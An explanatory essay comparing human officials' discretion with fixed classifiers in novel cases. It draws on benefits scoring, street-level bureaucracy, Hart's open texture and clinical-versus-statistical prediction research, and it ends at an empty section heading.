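# Can people redraw category boundaries in new cases better than fixed classifiers?

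## Categories, boundaries and cases nobody foresaw

Public agencies, courts and companies make many decisions by putting people and things into categories. A benefits office decides whether a claimant is single, a judge whether a defendant is high risk, and a social media company whether a photograph counts as nudity. Every category has a boundary between the cases it covers and the cases it does not. Legislators or managers may write the boundary down, or a computer program called a classifier may derive it from past cases. A classifier is fixed if its boundary is set before a case arrives and does not change while the program decides that case.

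An official who meets a case that nobody foresaw can ask what the category is for and reconsider its boundary, while a fixed classifier applies the boundary it has. Scholars have long disputed whether the official's freedom leads to better decisions. Some regard it as a real advantage of people over software, while others hold that people see exceptions far too readily and would do better to keep to the rule. More recently, the possibility that software might revise its own boundaries has complicated the argument.

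### From a score to a boundary

Suppose a benefits office pays more to single people than to members of a couple. Its program (an invented one) compares each claimant with another adult in the records and looks at two features: whether the two have the same registered address, and whether they share household bills. Each feature counts as 1 if true and 0 if false. The program then computes

score = 2 × (shared address) + 1 × (shared bills) − 1.5

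In a real system the weights 2 and 1 would come from training, a procedure that adjusts them until the scores fit a stock of past cases with known answers. The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), turns the score into a probability. A score of zero gives 50%, and higher scores approach 100% without reaching it. The office still has to choose a threshold. If it chooses 50%, the program has four possible results:

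| Shared address | Shared bills | Score | Probability of "couple" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 1.5 | 82% | couple |
| yes | no | 0.5 | 62% | couple |
| no | yes | −0.5 | 38% | single |
| no | no | −1.5 | 18% | single |

Weights and threshold together make the boundary. Here the address alone decides the output, and the bills only move the percentage.

Suppose two strangers take beds in the same homeless shelter. Both give the shelter as their address, and the records attach its single utility account to every resident. Both features equal 1, the score is 1.5, and the program returns "couple" at 82%, the highest figure it can produce. The answer is wrong, and moving the threshold will not help, because a married couple in a rented flat has the same inputs. Any threshold that classes the strangers as single would also class the couple as single.

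*Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) defines a group of cases as indistinguishable to a class of models if, within the group, no model's predictions covary with the outcome by more than a small tolerance. Cases with identical inputs are the extreme example. A person may still be able to tell such cases apart, and the researchers looked for evidence of this among 2,893 emergency patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. They sorted the patients by the nine inputs to a standard risk score, which produced 669 groups whose members could not be told apart using the score. Within these groups, doctors' decisions to admit or discharge still helped, on average, to predict who would suffer an adverse event. Most groups held only a handful of patients, so the comparison could not show which patients particularly needed a doctor's opinion.

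A doctor who examines a patient can notice things that are missing from a risk score's inputs. Facts available to the person but not to the program are called private information. They can improve a decision without changing the category. For example, a doctor who notices how ill someone looks may be applying the usual line between severe and mild bleeding, but with better facts.

Denmark has a program that does nearly the same job as the invented one. Udbetaling Danmark, which pays out many of the country's benefits, uses a model named "Really Single" to check people who receive child allowance or a pension supplement as single claimants. Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (2024) lists income, marital status, length of stay in the area and the size of the home among the model's known inputs. Unlike the shelter program, it is an anomaly detector, which picks out records unlike the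 majority, and Amnesty reports that its parameters include "unusual" or "atypical" living patterns. It may therefore flag a household of a kind nobody foresaw just because that household is unusual. The agency told Amnesty that a caseworker reviews each case before any action is taken. Amnesty acknowledged the review but concluded that automated flagging for investigation itself violated claimants' rights.

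### Overriding a result and revising a boundary

A caseworker who receives the shelter result has three options. She can follow the output, and two strangers will lose money. She can override it and record both people as single, but the program will still give the next pair from the same shelter an 82% probability of "couple", and their benefits will depend on who is on duty. Or her office can revise the boundary by deciding that a shelter address does not count as shared. The address feature then drops to 0, the score becomes −0.5, and the program returns "single", with a 38% probability of "couple", for this pair and every later pair like them.

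Revising the boundary takes more work than an override because somebody has to add a field to the program that separates a shelter from a block of flats. The new boundary also creates new mistakes, such as classifying a husband and wife as single too when they lose their home and move into the shelter together. Unlike an override, which confines its errors to one case, a revision repeats its errors and benefits until somebody revises the boundary again.

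A caseworker can move the boundary in practice without new software, by deciding to treat all shelter residents as single and persuading her colleagues to do the same. But an override doesn't imply that she has thought about the boundary. She may know that two residents the software classed as a couple have never met, or she may feel sorry for them, or she may have misread the file. In every case, the office's database will show an output of "couple" and a decision of "single".

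Most field studies count such disagreements, or overrides, and check how the cases turned out where they can. Overrides are only indirect evidence about revision. To observe revision itself, a researcher would have to follow later cases of the same kind and see whether officials treated them alike.

Many rules about human oversight also focus on the single decision. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world. He uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgment at the moment an algorithm makes a specific prediction, as distinct from institutional controls such as public task forces. Someone who follows these policies exactly may correct the shelter result every week for years without anyone changing the rule that produces it.

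### Rare, ambiguous and novel cases

A case can be difficult because it is rare, ambiguous or novel. A rare case seldom occurs, but the rule-makers may well have provided for it. The manual might have a paragraph on spouses who live in different countries for work, for example. In an ambiguous case, the facts are familiar, but people who know all of them still disagree, as they might about two old friends who have pooled their money for ten years. A novel case is unlike the cases the rule-makers had in mind or those in the training data. The shelter is novel, and would remain so even if the city opened ten more and such claims became common, at least until somebody updated the rule or the data.

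The program's percentage is a poor guide to these differences. The program gives flatmates with separate bills 62%, fairly close to 50%, and the strangers in the shelter 82%. Neither number measures whether the training data included similar cases. An office that refers only results near 50% to its caseworkers will therefore send them the flatmates but not the shelter cases.

An assessment system in the United States that determined who could have a state-funded caregiver included a field for foot problems. An assessor entered that one person had none, because the person was an amputee. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, use the case to explain why automated rules are brittle. Designers must settle all the criteria in advance, so the rules cannot account for a relevant detail that the designers did not anticipate. But a human made that entry,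 so people can also apply a category too literally when a form gives them no other option.

The same paper also gives the argument for fixed criteria. When officials apply different standards on different days, similar people receive different decisions, and nobody can plan around the result. Software at least applies its criteria the same way every time.

### Predicting an outcome and interpreting a policy

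What counts as a correct decision depends on the kind of category. "High risk" at a bail hearing is a forecast that a defendant will be rearrested or miss a court date. If the court releases the defendant, it can later check whether the forecast was right. Applying other categories means interpreting a policy. No later event can establish whether a photograph of a woman breastfeeding counted as nudity under a platform's rules. That depends on the rule's purpose, and the usual test is the judgment of people whose job is to apply it. "Couple" is largely an interpretive category, although the program's two features make it look like a matter of fact.

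Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe three forms of automation that bear on this distinction. Programmers can translate a written rule into code, train a model to imitate past human judgments, as in essay grading, or train a model to predict an outcome. Only the third form deals with predictive categories in the strict sense, and it also requires interpretation, because someone must choose which outcome to predict. For instance, developers often use arrests as a stand-in for crimes, although many crimes never lead to an arrest.

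In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested whether an interpretive category can be reduced to facts by asking people which features are present and then applying the rule mechanically. They used invented rules for clothing, school meals, pets in apartment buildings and online comments. Some participants saw only questions about features, such as whether a dog was large, and the researchers derived violations from the answers. Others read the rule and judged directly whether the item broke it. Each setting had 2,000 items, and 20 people judged each item under each condition.

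Participants who judged the rule directly found fewer violations. The average gap was below 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and between 15 and 20 for meals and pets. Telling the first group more about the context did not remove the gap. The researchers classed an item as contentious if at least 20% of its factual labels differed from the majority, which is a workable measure of ambiguity. The two conditions produced significantly different verdicts for 37.8% of all meals and about 63% of contentious ones. Models trained on the factual labels reported too many violations.

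Knowing that a rule is at stake changes what people will call a large dog, so it seems they do not simply establish the facts and then consult the rule. Likewise, a caseworker's answers to "do they share an address?" and "are they a couple for the purposes of this benefit?" might not be related by any formula. The experiment does not show that the more lenient verdicts were better, because it used people's direct judgments about the rule as its standard.

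### Officials at street level

The standard account of how officials use such freedom is *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), by the American political scientist Michael Lipsky. He applied the term "street-level bureaucrats" to public employees, such as teachers, police officers, social workers and judges, who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion, meaning freedom to choose among several permitted decisions. His central claim is that their individual decisions add up to the agency's policy, whatever the legislature intended.

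Lipsky doubted that managers could remove this discretion. Much street-level work is too complicated to reduce to instructions, and some requires responding to the individual. The public wants courts to be impartial, for example, but also to take account of unusual circumstances. Discretion also supports workers' self-respect and encourages clients to believe that the worker can help them. Adding rules does not necessarily reduce discretion. Lipsky observed that there were so many welfare regulations, and they changed so often, that staff could enforce them only selectively.

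One of his cases comes close to boundary revision. US Veterans Administration hospitals were not allowed to treat outpatients, except for people who needed tests or other care before an expected admission. Doctors used the exception for patients they did not really expect to admit. When the agency allowed outpatient treatment, one hospital took 148 patients into the new program in five months, while the number under the old exception fell from 122 to 73. Fifty-one patients moved directly from the exception to the new program. The doctors had stretched "expected to be admitted" to cover a class of people the rule excluded, and the agency later changed the rule in the same direction.

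Officials can also use discretion against a rule's purpose, as some did at the Boston Housing Authority. To integrate its projects racially, the authority adopted a rule that applicants would receive offers only in the three projects with the highest vacancy rates. Employees who wanted to keep favoring elderly white tenants interpreted the exceptions generously for them, coached them on how to qualify as emergencies, and processed everyone else routinely. Lipsky also argued that heavy caseloads push officials toward shortcuts and stereotypes even in ordinary work, so that they too process people by type. His account is the starting point for a later theory of "street-level algorithms", which contrasts officials with software on this point.

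### Two problems of measurement

Studies that compare people with programs often report the AUC (area under the curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, a program might give scores of 82% and 62% to two claimants who live as couples, and 82% and 18% to two single claimants, the first of them a shelter resident. Of the four pairings, the program ranks two correctly, gets one wrong and ties on one, so the AUC is 2.5 / 4, or about 0.63. After the revision, the shelter resident's score drops to 38% and the AUC rises to 1. In a caseload of thousands, though, correcting one such score would hardly change the AUC, so a program can have a high AUC and still fail on nearly every novel case.

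The other difficulty is that outcomes are often missing, and not at random. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of bail, where researchers learn whether a defendant returns to court only if the judge releases that defendant. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that a program trained on the observed outcomes estimates the chance of an event among people an official has already selected, which may differ from the chance among everyone.

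Selective labels also mean that only some disagreements between a person and a program can be checked. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls working with a microlender's records. Repayment data showed who was right when the loan officer had approved an applicant the program would have refused, but when the officer had refused someone the program would have approved, there was no loan to check. Private information makes the problem worse, as *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also stresses. If judges detain people for reasons that aren't in the records, released defendants with similar records are a misleading substitute for them.

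Child protection has the same gap, since some outcomes appear only in cases that staff choose to investigate. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) puts tasks with labels from human annotators in a separate group, because the decision does not affect the label in those tasks. Researchers can have people label every photograph in a set, including those a moderator removed, but these labels are also human judgments, with the same disagreement that Balagopalan and colleagues found.

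## The view that officials redraw the boundary while they decide

The fullest statement of the case for human revision comes from two computer scientists at Stanford University. Alkhatib and Bernstein (2019), in *Street–Level Algorithms*, took Lipsky's account of officials and applied it to software. They call a program a street-level algorithm if it deals directly with people and makes decisions about them, for example by removing a photograph, withholding a worker's pay or recommending bail. They argue that such programs make baffling decisions in situations where officials do not, for the following reasons:

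1. However much data the designers collect, some cases will be unlike anything in it.
2. An official who meets such a case can use it to refine her understanding of the policy before she decides.
3. A program applies the boundary it already has, and can refine that boundary only afterwards, when somebody supplies feedback or new training data.
4. Programs therefore make errors in novel cases that officials avoid.

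The conclusion follows only if officials use their ability to refine a policy, and use it well. Alkhatib and Bernstein support their argument with examples and theory but did not measure error rates for officials or programs.

They call the official's ability reflexivity, which means thinking about one's own role in a situation and the effects of one's decision. A police officer who arrives at a strange scene can recognize that it is strange, work out how the rules should apply, and act. She then draws on that decision at the next scene of the same kind, so in deciding one case she also revises the boundary.

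### The loop-and-a-half delay

Alkhatib and Bernstein say that programs have a "loop-and-a-half" delay. In the example of the two strangers in the homeless shelter, the program classifies them as a "couple", they complain, and the engineers retrain the program, which completes one loop. Halfway through the second loop, the program classifies the next pair from the shelter as "single", and they are the first to receive a decision based on the new boundary. A caseworker who notices the problem when the first pair applies can revise the boundary before she decides their claim.

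Many programs receive feedback only when somebody complains about a wrong decision, so the feedback may never come. If the two strangers leave without complaining, the program has nothing to learn from. Reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts itself in response to rewards and penalties, does not remove the delay either, because the reward comes after the action.

One remedy is for the program to refer doubtful cases to a person before it decides. Alkhatib and Bernstein accept this for low-confidence results, but a program can also misclassify a novel case with high confidence, as with the shelter pair. Their example is a moderation program that has to classify a slur coined after its training. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes how Pääkkönen and colleagues extended the theory by arguing that designers should find the sources of uncertainty in a process and keep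 human discretion there. That would help with known difficulties, such as long-separated spouses, but the designers of the benefits program did not know that shelters would be difficult to classify.

Alkhatib and Bernstein stated that their argument assumed programs would keep needing feedback or retraining, and they acknowledged that new methods might change this. Systems that read a written policy when making a decision now put that assumption in doubt.

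### Why more data might not help

The usual response to a program's mistakes is to train it on more examples. Alkhatib and Bernstein give two main reasons why this cannot fix the problem. One is that culture changes. The data come from what statisticians call a nonstationary process, in which the distribution of words, topics and meanings shifts over time, sometimes abruptly. Adding more old examples does not show the program what has changed since they were collected.

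A company that retrains its program on new data every night will repeat a mistake for less time than one that retrains it every year, but the first people affected will still get a decision based on the old boundary. A caseworker who learned twenty years ago what a couple looks like may also be out of date, and she has to realize this before she can correct it.

The other reason is that some combinations of traits are extremely rare. Suppose six traits each occur independently in one person in ten. Then one person in a million will have all six. An agency with 10,000 past files can expect 0.01 such people, so it almost certainly has none. With a million files, it can expect one.

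However, a program doesn't always need examples of the exact combination. If each trait changes the outcome by a fixed amount regardless of the others, the program can learn the six amounts from people who have only one or two of the traits, and add them up. This method fails on rare combinations when the traits mean something together that they do not mean separately. Alkhatib and Bernstein have such cases in mind, and draw on research on intersectionality, which holds that being both a woman and a person of color, for example, is a distinct situation and not the sum of two others.

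An official is unlikely to have seen the rare combination either, because nobody handles a million claims in a career. If she does better than the program, it must be because she can reason from the policy's purpose or find out more about the claimant.

### Photographs, videos, piecework and bail

The paper's clearest example is Facebook. In 2008 mothers protested because the company had applied its ban on nudity to photographs of them breastfeeding. Facebook changed its policy to allow such photographs, but its moderation team soon met cases that the change had not settled. The team had to decide whether a photograph showed breastfeeding if the baby wasn't eating, or if an older child, an adult or an animal was at the breast. They debated what each answer would imply and where the boundary should be. The software that Facebook later used to detect nudity simply removed several of these kinds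 of photograph, as it had been trained to do.

The moderators were revising a boundary, because their answers would govern later photographs. But the episode began when a company run by people enforced a bad boundary, received complaints and then changed its policy. Alkhatib and Bernstein attribute the same delay to software. The moderators could also discuss the problem as a team, whereas one moderator alone with a long queue might just have applied the ban.

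YouTube uses software to judge whether videos are suitable for advertisers, and creators earn no advertising income from videos that fail. The software labeled videos by transgender creators as sexually explicit. When creators removed the word "transgender" from a title and changed nothing else, the video could earn money again. Meanwhile, the software approved children's cartoons in which characters tortured and killed each other, and some of these cartoons reached YouTube Kids.

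Alkhatib and Bernstein compare YouTube's software to police officers who supervise street performers. Performers constantly try new things, and an officer must decide on the spot how strictly to enforce the law. The software classifies new performances using past data, and may make hundreds of thousands of decisions before anyone updates it.

These videos probably didn't require a new boundary, though. A discussion of gender identity is not sexually explicit in the ordinary sense, so a competent reviewer could have approved the videos under the existing rule. The program seems to have learned a bad substitute for the category, one that gave too much weight to a single word. This is good evidence that software misclassifies things, but weaker evidence that people do better because they revise categories.

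In crowd work, people do small online tasks for small payments, on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Software often checks each answer against other workers' answers or a stored correct one. Suppose nine workers label an animal in a photograph "dog" and the tenth, who knows more about animals, correctly labels it "wolf". A program that scores answers by agreement will count the expert's answer as an error, and she may lose her pay. The program cannot distinguish a novel answer from a wrong one, and a new type of task has no past data that might help it do so.

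Alkhatib and Bernstein contrast this with a factory foreman, who could evaluate an unusual piece of work in light of the circumstances. But the foreman may do better, without revising any category, because he can get private information by questioning the worker and inspecting the work. We also don't know how often foremen withheld pay unfairly. The comparison leaves out cost, too. An employer who pays a few cents for a label is unlikely to pay somebody to discuss it.

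The last example is bail, where programs predict whether a defendant will return to court. Alkhatib and Bernstein review evidence that these programs reproduce or worsen racial bias. A judge can hear about circumstances for which the program has no field. They ask why anyone would hold trials if every relevant circumstance were known in advance, since a legislature could then publish a table of facts and verdicts.

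But bail is a predictive category, so both judge and program can be partly checked against later events. Alkhatib and Bernstein themselves cite an estimate that a program could reduce jailing by 40% with no change in crime. Even if that is right, the program might do badly with the few defendants whose circumstances are new, but the example contains no evidence that judges do better with them.

### Vehicles in the park

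In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), the Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids people to take vehicles into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or airplanes. Hart said that a general word must have a core of settled meaning, surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases.

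Logic cannot decide the debatable cases. If no vehicles may enter and a thing is a vehicle, it follows that the thing may not enter, but somebody first has to decide whether a roller skate is a vehicle. Hart thought such a decision could still be rational, and he suggested that its soundness depends on some idea of what the law ought to be.

In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his book *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart called this feature of rules "open texture" and explained why better drafting could not eliminate it. Legislators cannot foresee every combination of facts, so their aims are incomplete. When they banned cars from the park, they decided that peace and quiet mattered more than driving there. Nobody had thought of electric toy cars, so they had not settled whether quiet also mattered more than a child's pleasure in driving one. Whoever decides that case must choose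 between the two interests, which makes the rule's aim more definite.

This supports Alkhatib and Bernstein's argument better than the shortage of data does. If nobody has yet decided how to weigh quiet against toy cars, even a complete record of past decisions will not contain the answer. A program can still classify the toy car by extending the pattern of earlier decisions, but nobody will have considered the choice between quiet and toy cars.

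Hart described a similar error among lawyers, which he called formalism. A formalist picks out certain features of the plain cases and treats them as necessary and sufficient in every later case, whatever the consequences. This makes decisions predictable, but it means "blindly prejudging" cases about which the rule-makers know nothing. A fixed classifier does much the same when it applies the same weights and threshold to every new case.

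Hart did not think officials should be free to reconsider every rule, because people need rules they can apply to themselves without asking an official. He thought courts could treat too much as open as well as too little. The right balance depends on the subject. Few circumstances make us think differently about killing, so a general prohibition with a short list of exceptions works well. It does not matter which side of the road people drive on, provided the rule is clear and everyone follows it. By contrast, a "fair rate" for an industry to charge varies so much with circumstances that a legislature may leave the details to a regulator.

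Courts can also make their revisions last. A judge can narrow the rule from an earlier case by finding a relevant difference, or widen it by discarding a restriction, and later courts may have to follow the new version. A caseworker who decides that a shelter is not a shared home usually cannot require her colleagues to follow that decision.

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought that Hart gave too much weight to the ordinary meaning of words. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) argued that we must consult a rule's purpose to know what it covers. *Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) explains his counterexample, a military truck in perfect working order used as a war memorial in the park. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but Fuller denied that the rule against vehicles clearly excluded it. Schauer reads this as an attack on the idea that language alone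 can establish a core of plain cases.

The shelter claim is more like the truck than the roller skates. Roller skates look doubtful from the start, so an official would probably stop to think about them, and a program might give them a score near 50%. The truck has every feature of a vehicle, just as the strangers have both features of a couple. An official will see the difficulty only if she is already thinking about what the rule is for. If Fuller is right, she has to think about the rule's purpose even in cases that look clear, which gives her more chances both to correct the rule and to misapply it.

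### Vague and conflicting instructions

Hart was mainly concerned with courts, but most officials work under less tidy rules. Bernardo Zacka, a political theorist, spent eight months as a receptionist at an antipoverty agency in the northeastern United States. In *When the State Meets the Street* (2017), he argues that officials must often act on instructions that are vague, ambiguous or in conflict. They have to be efficient, fair, responsive to individual needs and respectful, and meeting one of these demands may make it harder to meet another. For example, if an official spends extra time with a client who has a complicated problem, everyone else waits longer.

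On Zacka's first day, a case manager told him he could send her someone without an appointment if he thought the person needed to see her. Nobody told him what "needed" meant. He learned over the following months from colleagues, whose advice varied considerably. In such a job, the agency has never fully drawn the boundary, so the official has no known boundary to depart from.

Zacka concludes that officials must adapt and refine administrative categories because the world often doesn't fit them. Agencies can settle some questions by rule, but Zacka warns, as Hart does, that settling them too far in advance means prejudging cases blindly. Green draws on both Lipsky and Zacka when he sets out the case for discretion, which is that a rigid formal logic would prevent officials from adapting decisions to new situations.

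When a rule is vague, somebody must choose how to apply it, but the vagueness does not establish who should choose. An agency could leave the meaning of "needed" to its receptionists, ask a committee to define it, or train a program on the choices of its most experienced staff. Anyone who prefers the receptionists must believe that they will notice the features of a case that matter and weigh them reasonably.

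### Whether officials notice, and how they revise

Zacka's own first day gives some reason for doubt, because he turned people away as mechanically as a program would. The agency was busy with applications for help with winter heating and had stopped seeing people without appointments. Many clients did not know this, and some had taken time off work to come. When a man with two screaming children shouted at him in frustration, Zacka considered trying to help, decided he couldn't, and said he was just doing his job. He sincerely believed he had no choice. When the case manager made her offer a few hours later, he learned that there had been some room for exceptions.

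He thinks the problem is general. Ethical questions "do not come with a label", so an official must notice that a case raises one before she can think about it. The pressures of the work narrow what officials notice. Some become indifferent, some concentrate on enforcing rules, and others concentrate on caring for clients. An official can change in any of these ways and remain competent and dedicated, but she will then notice only some of the reasons for treating a case differently.

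Alkhatib and Bernstein make a similar concession. Following Lipsky, they say people need appeals because officials sometimes fail to see at first that a case is unusual. But an official who learns this on appeal has decided first and revised later, as software does. Officials then differ from software in degree, depending on how often they notice that a case is unusual before they decide it.

Records of officials' decisions give indirect evidence about this view. In *Discretionary Trees*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2023) used machine learning to study how caseworkers allocated services to households. The caseworkers' decisions were highly predictable overall, but simple rules accounted for only some of the predictable decisions. The researchers treated decisions outside those rules as uses of discretion. Caseworkers typically used discretion only for households that would count as less vulnerable.

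If a model can predict most decisions from the records, most decisions probably do not depend on circumstances missing from the records. This is not surprising, since most cases are ordinary, and it does not show how caseworkers decided the few unusual ones. The pattern for less vulnerable households is harder to interpret. Caseworkers may have seen special circumstances in those cases, or the rules may have given them less choice in the others.

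*Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models overrides as a limited budget that an official uses over a fixed period. She should save her overrides if a few rare cases would benefit enormously from them, but use them routinely and early if the possible gains are all fairly modest. In the paper's data, override rates were highest on Mondays and early in the fiscal year. Unusual cases have no obvious reason to cluster at the start of a fiscal year, though they might accumulate over a weekend, so at least some overrides must have had causes other than novelty.

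Officials who revise a boundary may also make it worse. Alkhatib and Bernstein acknowledge that officials have often been agents of prejudice, and mention insurance guidelines that described racially integrated neighborhoods as inherently less safe than white ones. Even well-meant exceptions can be unfair. Research they cite suggests that women are less likely to ask for exceptions. If so, an instructor who waives a course requirement for every student who asks will help more men than women.

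Lipsky mentions prison guards who file damaging reports on inmates for "silent insolence". The guard decides what counts as a dirty look and can move the boundary from one inmate to the next. Discretion can also produce categories that no policy contains. The Kirk Center's review of *When the State Meets the Street* describes Zacka's account of officials who come to sort their clients into the deserving and the undeserving. This sorting fits the definition of a boundary revision because the new line also applies to later cases.

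In *Equity and equality in street-level public service delivery*, Raaphorst, Lotta and colleagues note that discretion can either perpetuate stereotypes or make services more equitable by taking account of people's different backgrounds. A program trained on prejudiced decisions will also tend to repeat them. But we cannot safely infer from the program's faults that an official would have decided better, because the official might also have relied on stereotypes.

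The missing error rates matter because, when novel cases are rare, a caseworker who is good at recognizing them can still make more errors overall than a fixed program. Suppose, hypothetically, that an office receives 1,000 claims, of which ten are novel, and that its program gets all ten wrong and the other 990 right. A caseworker notices five of the novel claims and decides four of them correctly. If she also decides every ordinary claim correctly, she makes six errors to the program's ten. But if she makes unjustified exceptions in 1% of the ordinary claims, she adds about ten errors, for a total of about 16. To beat the program, she must make fewer than four such mistakes in the 990 ordinary claims, a rate below about 0.4%.

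### Scoring decisions without an agreed answer

The calculation assumes that somebody can tell a good revision from a bad one, but with an interpretive category there may be no agreed answer to compare the revision with. Suppose a company asks people to label 100 photographs under a ban on nudity, and ten of the photographs show breastfeeding. The labelers mark only those ten as violations. A program trained on similar labels marks the same ten and scores 100%. A moderator who believes the ban was never meant for nursing mothers leaves the ten photographs up and scores 90%.

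The company then allows breastfeeding and asks people to label the set again. The moderator now scores 100% and the program 90%, although neither has changed any decisions. The scores measure agreement with the labelers, and the dispute was about whether the labelers had drawn the boundary in the right place.

Hart's analysis suggests that this difficulty is more than a shortage of good labels. He wrote that an authority setting a fair rate has to find a reasonable compromise between conflicting interests and cannot proceed as if there were a single correct answer. Likewise, if nobody has settled whether quiet matters more than toy cars, a park keeper who admits a toy car has not discovered a fact that a stricter colleague overlooked.

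Researchers might use the majority's opinion as the standard, as Balagopalan and colleagues did by taking people's direct judgments of a rule as their reference. But then anyone who sees a good reason for a change before most people do will count as wrong. Researchers could instead wait to see whether the agency adopts the revision. By that standard, the Veterans Administration doctors who stretched the rule on outpatients were right, because the agency later allowed outpatient treatment. But an agency may adopt a practice because it is cheap or because its staff refuse to stop.

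Hart argues that a supreme court's ruling can be final and still be wrong. He compares the court to the official scorer in a game, whose rulings are final even if he makes an honest mistake or is drunk. The players can still point to the scoring rule and say that he was wrong. If the score were whatever he chose to record, they would be playing a different game, which Hart calls "scorer's discretion".

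The comparison also shows that officials' decisions can be criticized. A park keeper who admits an ordinary motorcycle because he likes the rider has broken the rule, even if he explains himself sincerely. In less obvious cases, researchers can still check the facts behind a revision, such as whether the two shelter residents had ever met. They can also check whether the official's reason applies equally to the next case, and whether she treats that case the same way. These checks can expose arbitrary decisions, though they will not produce an accuracy rate.

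They do require good records, and Lipsky explains why these are scarce. Officials often work out of their supervisors' sight and write the files themselves, often sketchily and with later criticism in mind. He also argues that the more discretion a job requires, the harder it is to measure how well someone does it. If each client may need a different response, a manager cannot list the right responses in advance. Clients' satisfaction is not an adequate measure either, since a popular judge may not be the fairest one.

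### The value of a reason

A decision may also be valuable for reasons other than its accuracy. Zacka argues that how officials treat people matters as much as what people receive, because meetings with officials also show people what standing they have with the state. Officials explain the rules, and the reasons they give affect whether people trust the state and regard it as legitimate.

An explanation also gives people something to contest. A shelter resident who is told she lost money because she and another claimant "share a home" can reply that they sleep in a dormitory with forty other people. She would find it much harder to contest a letter that reports an 82% probability. Alkhatib and Bernstein therefore suggest that programs show people the past cases most similar to their own, so they can point out the differences, and that agencies provide a fair appeal.

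This is a good argument for giving reasons and listening to objections, but it supports boundary revision only indirectly. An official can listen carefully and explain the rule but still apply it unchanged, or she can use her discretion without giving a reason. Zacka found that he could hide his discretion by repeating that he was just doing his job. A shelter resident who receives a courteous, clear but mistaken explanation still has less money to live on, unless she can use the explanation to get the decision changed.

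## The view that people see too many exceptions

Several psychologists have argued that experts regularly fail to do better than a fixed rule because they make too many unjustified exceptions. They think an expert who departs from a sound rule is wrong more often than right, and would do better to apply the rule even when a case looks special.

Their evidence comes from studies that compare two ways of making predictions from facts. In clinical prediction, a person weighs the facts in her head. The term covers parole boards, bank officers and admissions committees as well as doctors. In statistical (or actuarial) prediction, a formula derived from past cases combines the facts the same way every time. Such a formula becomes a fixed classifier, often a very crude one, when a threshold is added.

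### From parole to a meta-analysis

In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 parolees in Illinois. He listed 21 factors, such as the type of offense and whether the man had held a job, and counted how many were in each man's favor. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reports that one of the 68 men with at least 16 favorable factors committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Prison psychiatrists also made predictions. According to *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996), they predicted success slightly better than the count did but failure much worse, and they left many cases undecided. Recht's figures are more favorable to the psychiatrists and show that one of them predicted failure as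 well as the count did.

Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, reviewed about 20 such comparisons in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). In one of the early studies, college counselors predicted students' first-year grades. The counselors had test scores, school grades, a personality inventory, an eight-page form about the student's background and an interview. The formula used one aptitude score and the school grades. It predicted women's grades about as well as the counselors did and men's grades better.

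Meehl separated the kind of information from the way of combining it. A formula can include a nurse's note that a patient seems withdrawn, and a clinician can use a test score in forming an overall impression. Meehl asked only which way of combining the facts predicted outcomes more accurately. Grove and Meehl later found that the formula did at least as well in almost every study they reviewed.

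Meehl restated the case with Robyn Dawes and David Faust in *Science* in 1989. Dawes, Faust and Meehl's *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (1993) lists ten areas in which formulas had beaten experts, including bankruptcy, heart attacks and academic success. It begins with parole in Pennsylvania, where interviewers rated each prisoner's prospects and the board followed their recommendations in all but one of 743 cases. The ratings hardly predicted who would fail on parole within a year. The largest correlation was .06, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A formula using three facts from the record reached .22, which is also poor.

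This comparison suffers from selective labels. The board refused parole to about 15% of the prisoners, presumably those who had worried the interviewers most, so nobody learned how they would have behaved on parole. Dawes and colleagues replied to this kind of objection that critics have to invent a new explanation for each study and have no data to support any of these explanations. That is a good reply to critics who dismiss the whole literature, but it doesn't solve the problem of missing outcomes in the parole comparison.

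In 2000 William Grove and four colleagues published a much larger meta-analysis, covering 136 studies. They searched for studies published in English since the 1920s that compared people's predictions with those of a mechanical procedure, meaning any explicit method that always gives the same answer for the same inputs. Both methods had to make predictions about the same individuals. The procedure never had information that the clinicians lacked, and in most of the studies the clinicians had extra information.

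Grove and Meehl explain that a study counted as a win only if the gap was at least about as large as the one between 50% and 60% correct. Recht reports that the mechanical method won in 46% of cases and the clinicians in just under 6%, while 48% were close to ties. Experience and training made little difference to how clinicians fared against the formula. Grove and Meehl had hoped to find areas in which clinicians could specialize, but the eight studies that clinicians won had nothing obvious in common. A 2006 review by Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues, which Recht also reports, similarly found that statistical methods did better on 52% of 48 predictions and clinicians on 10%, with ties on the other 38%.

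Because many of the results were ties, the argument for the formula depends partly on its lower cost. Meehl estimated that a case conference at the Veterans Administration cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula.

### Why simple formulas do well

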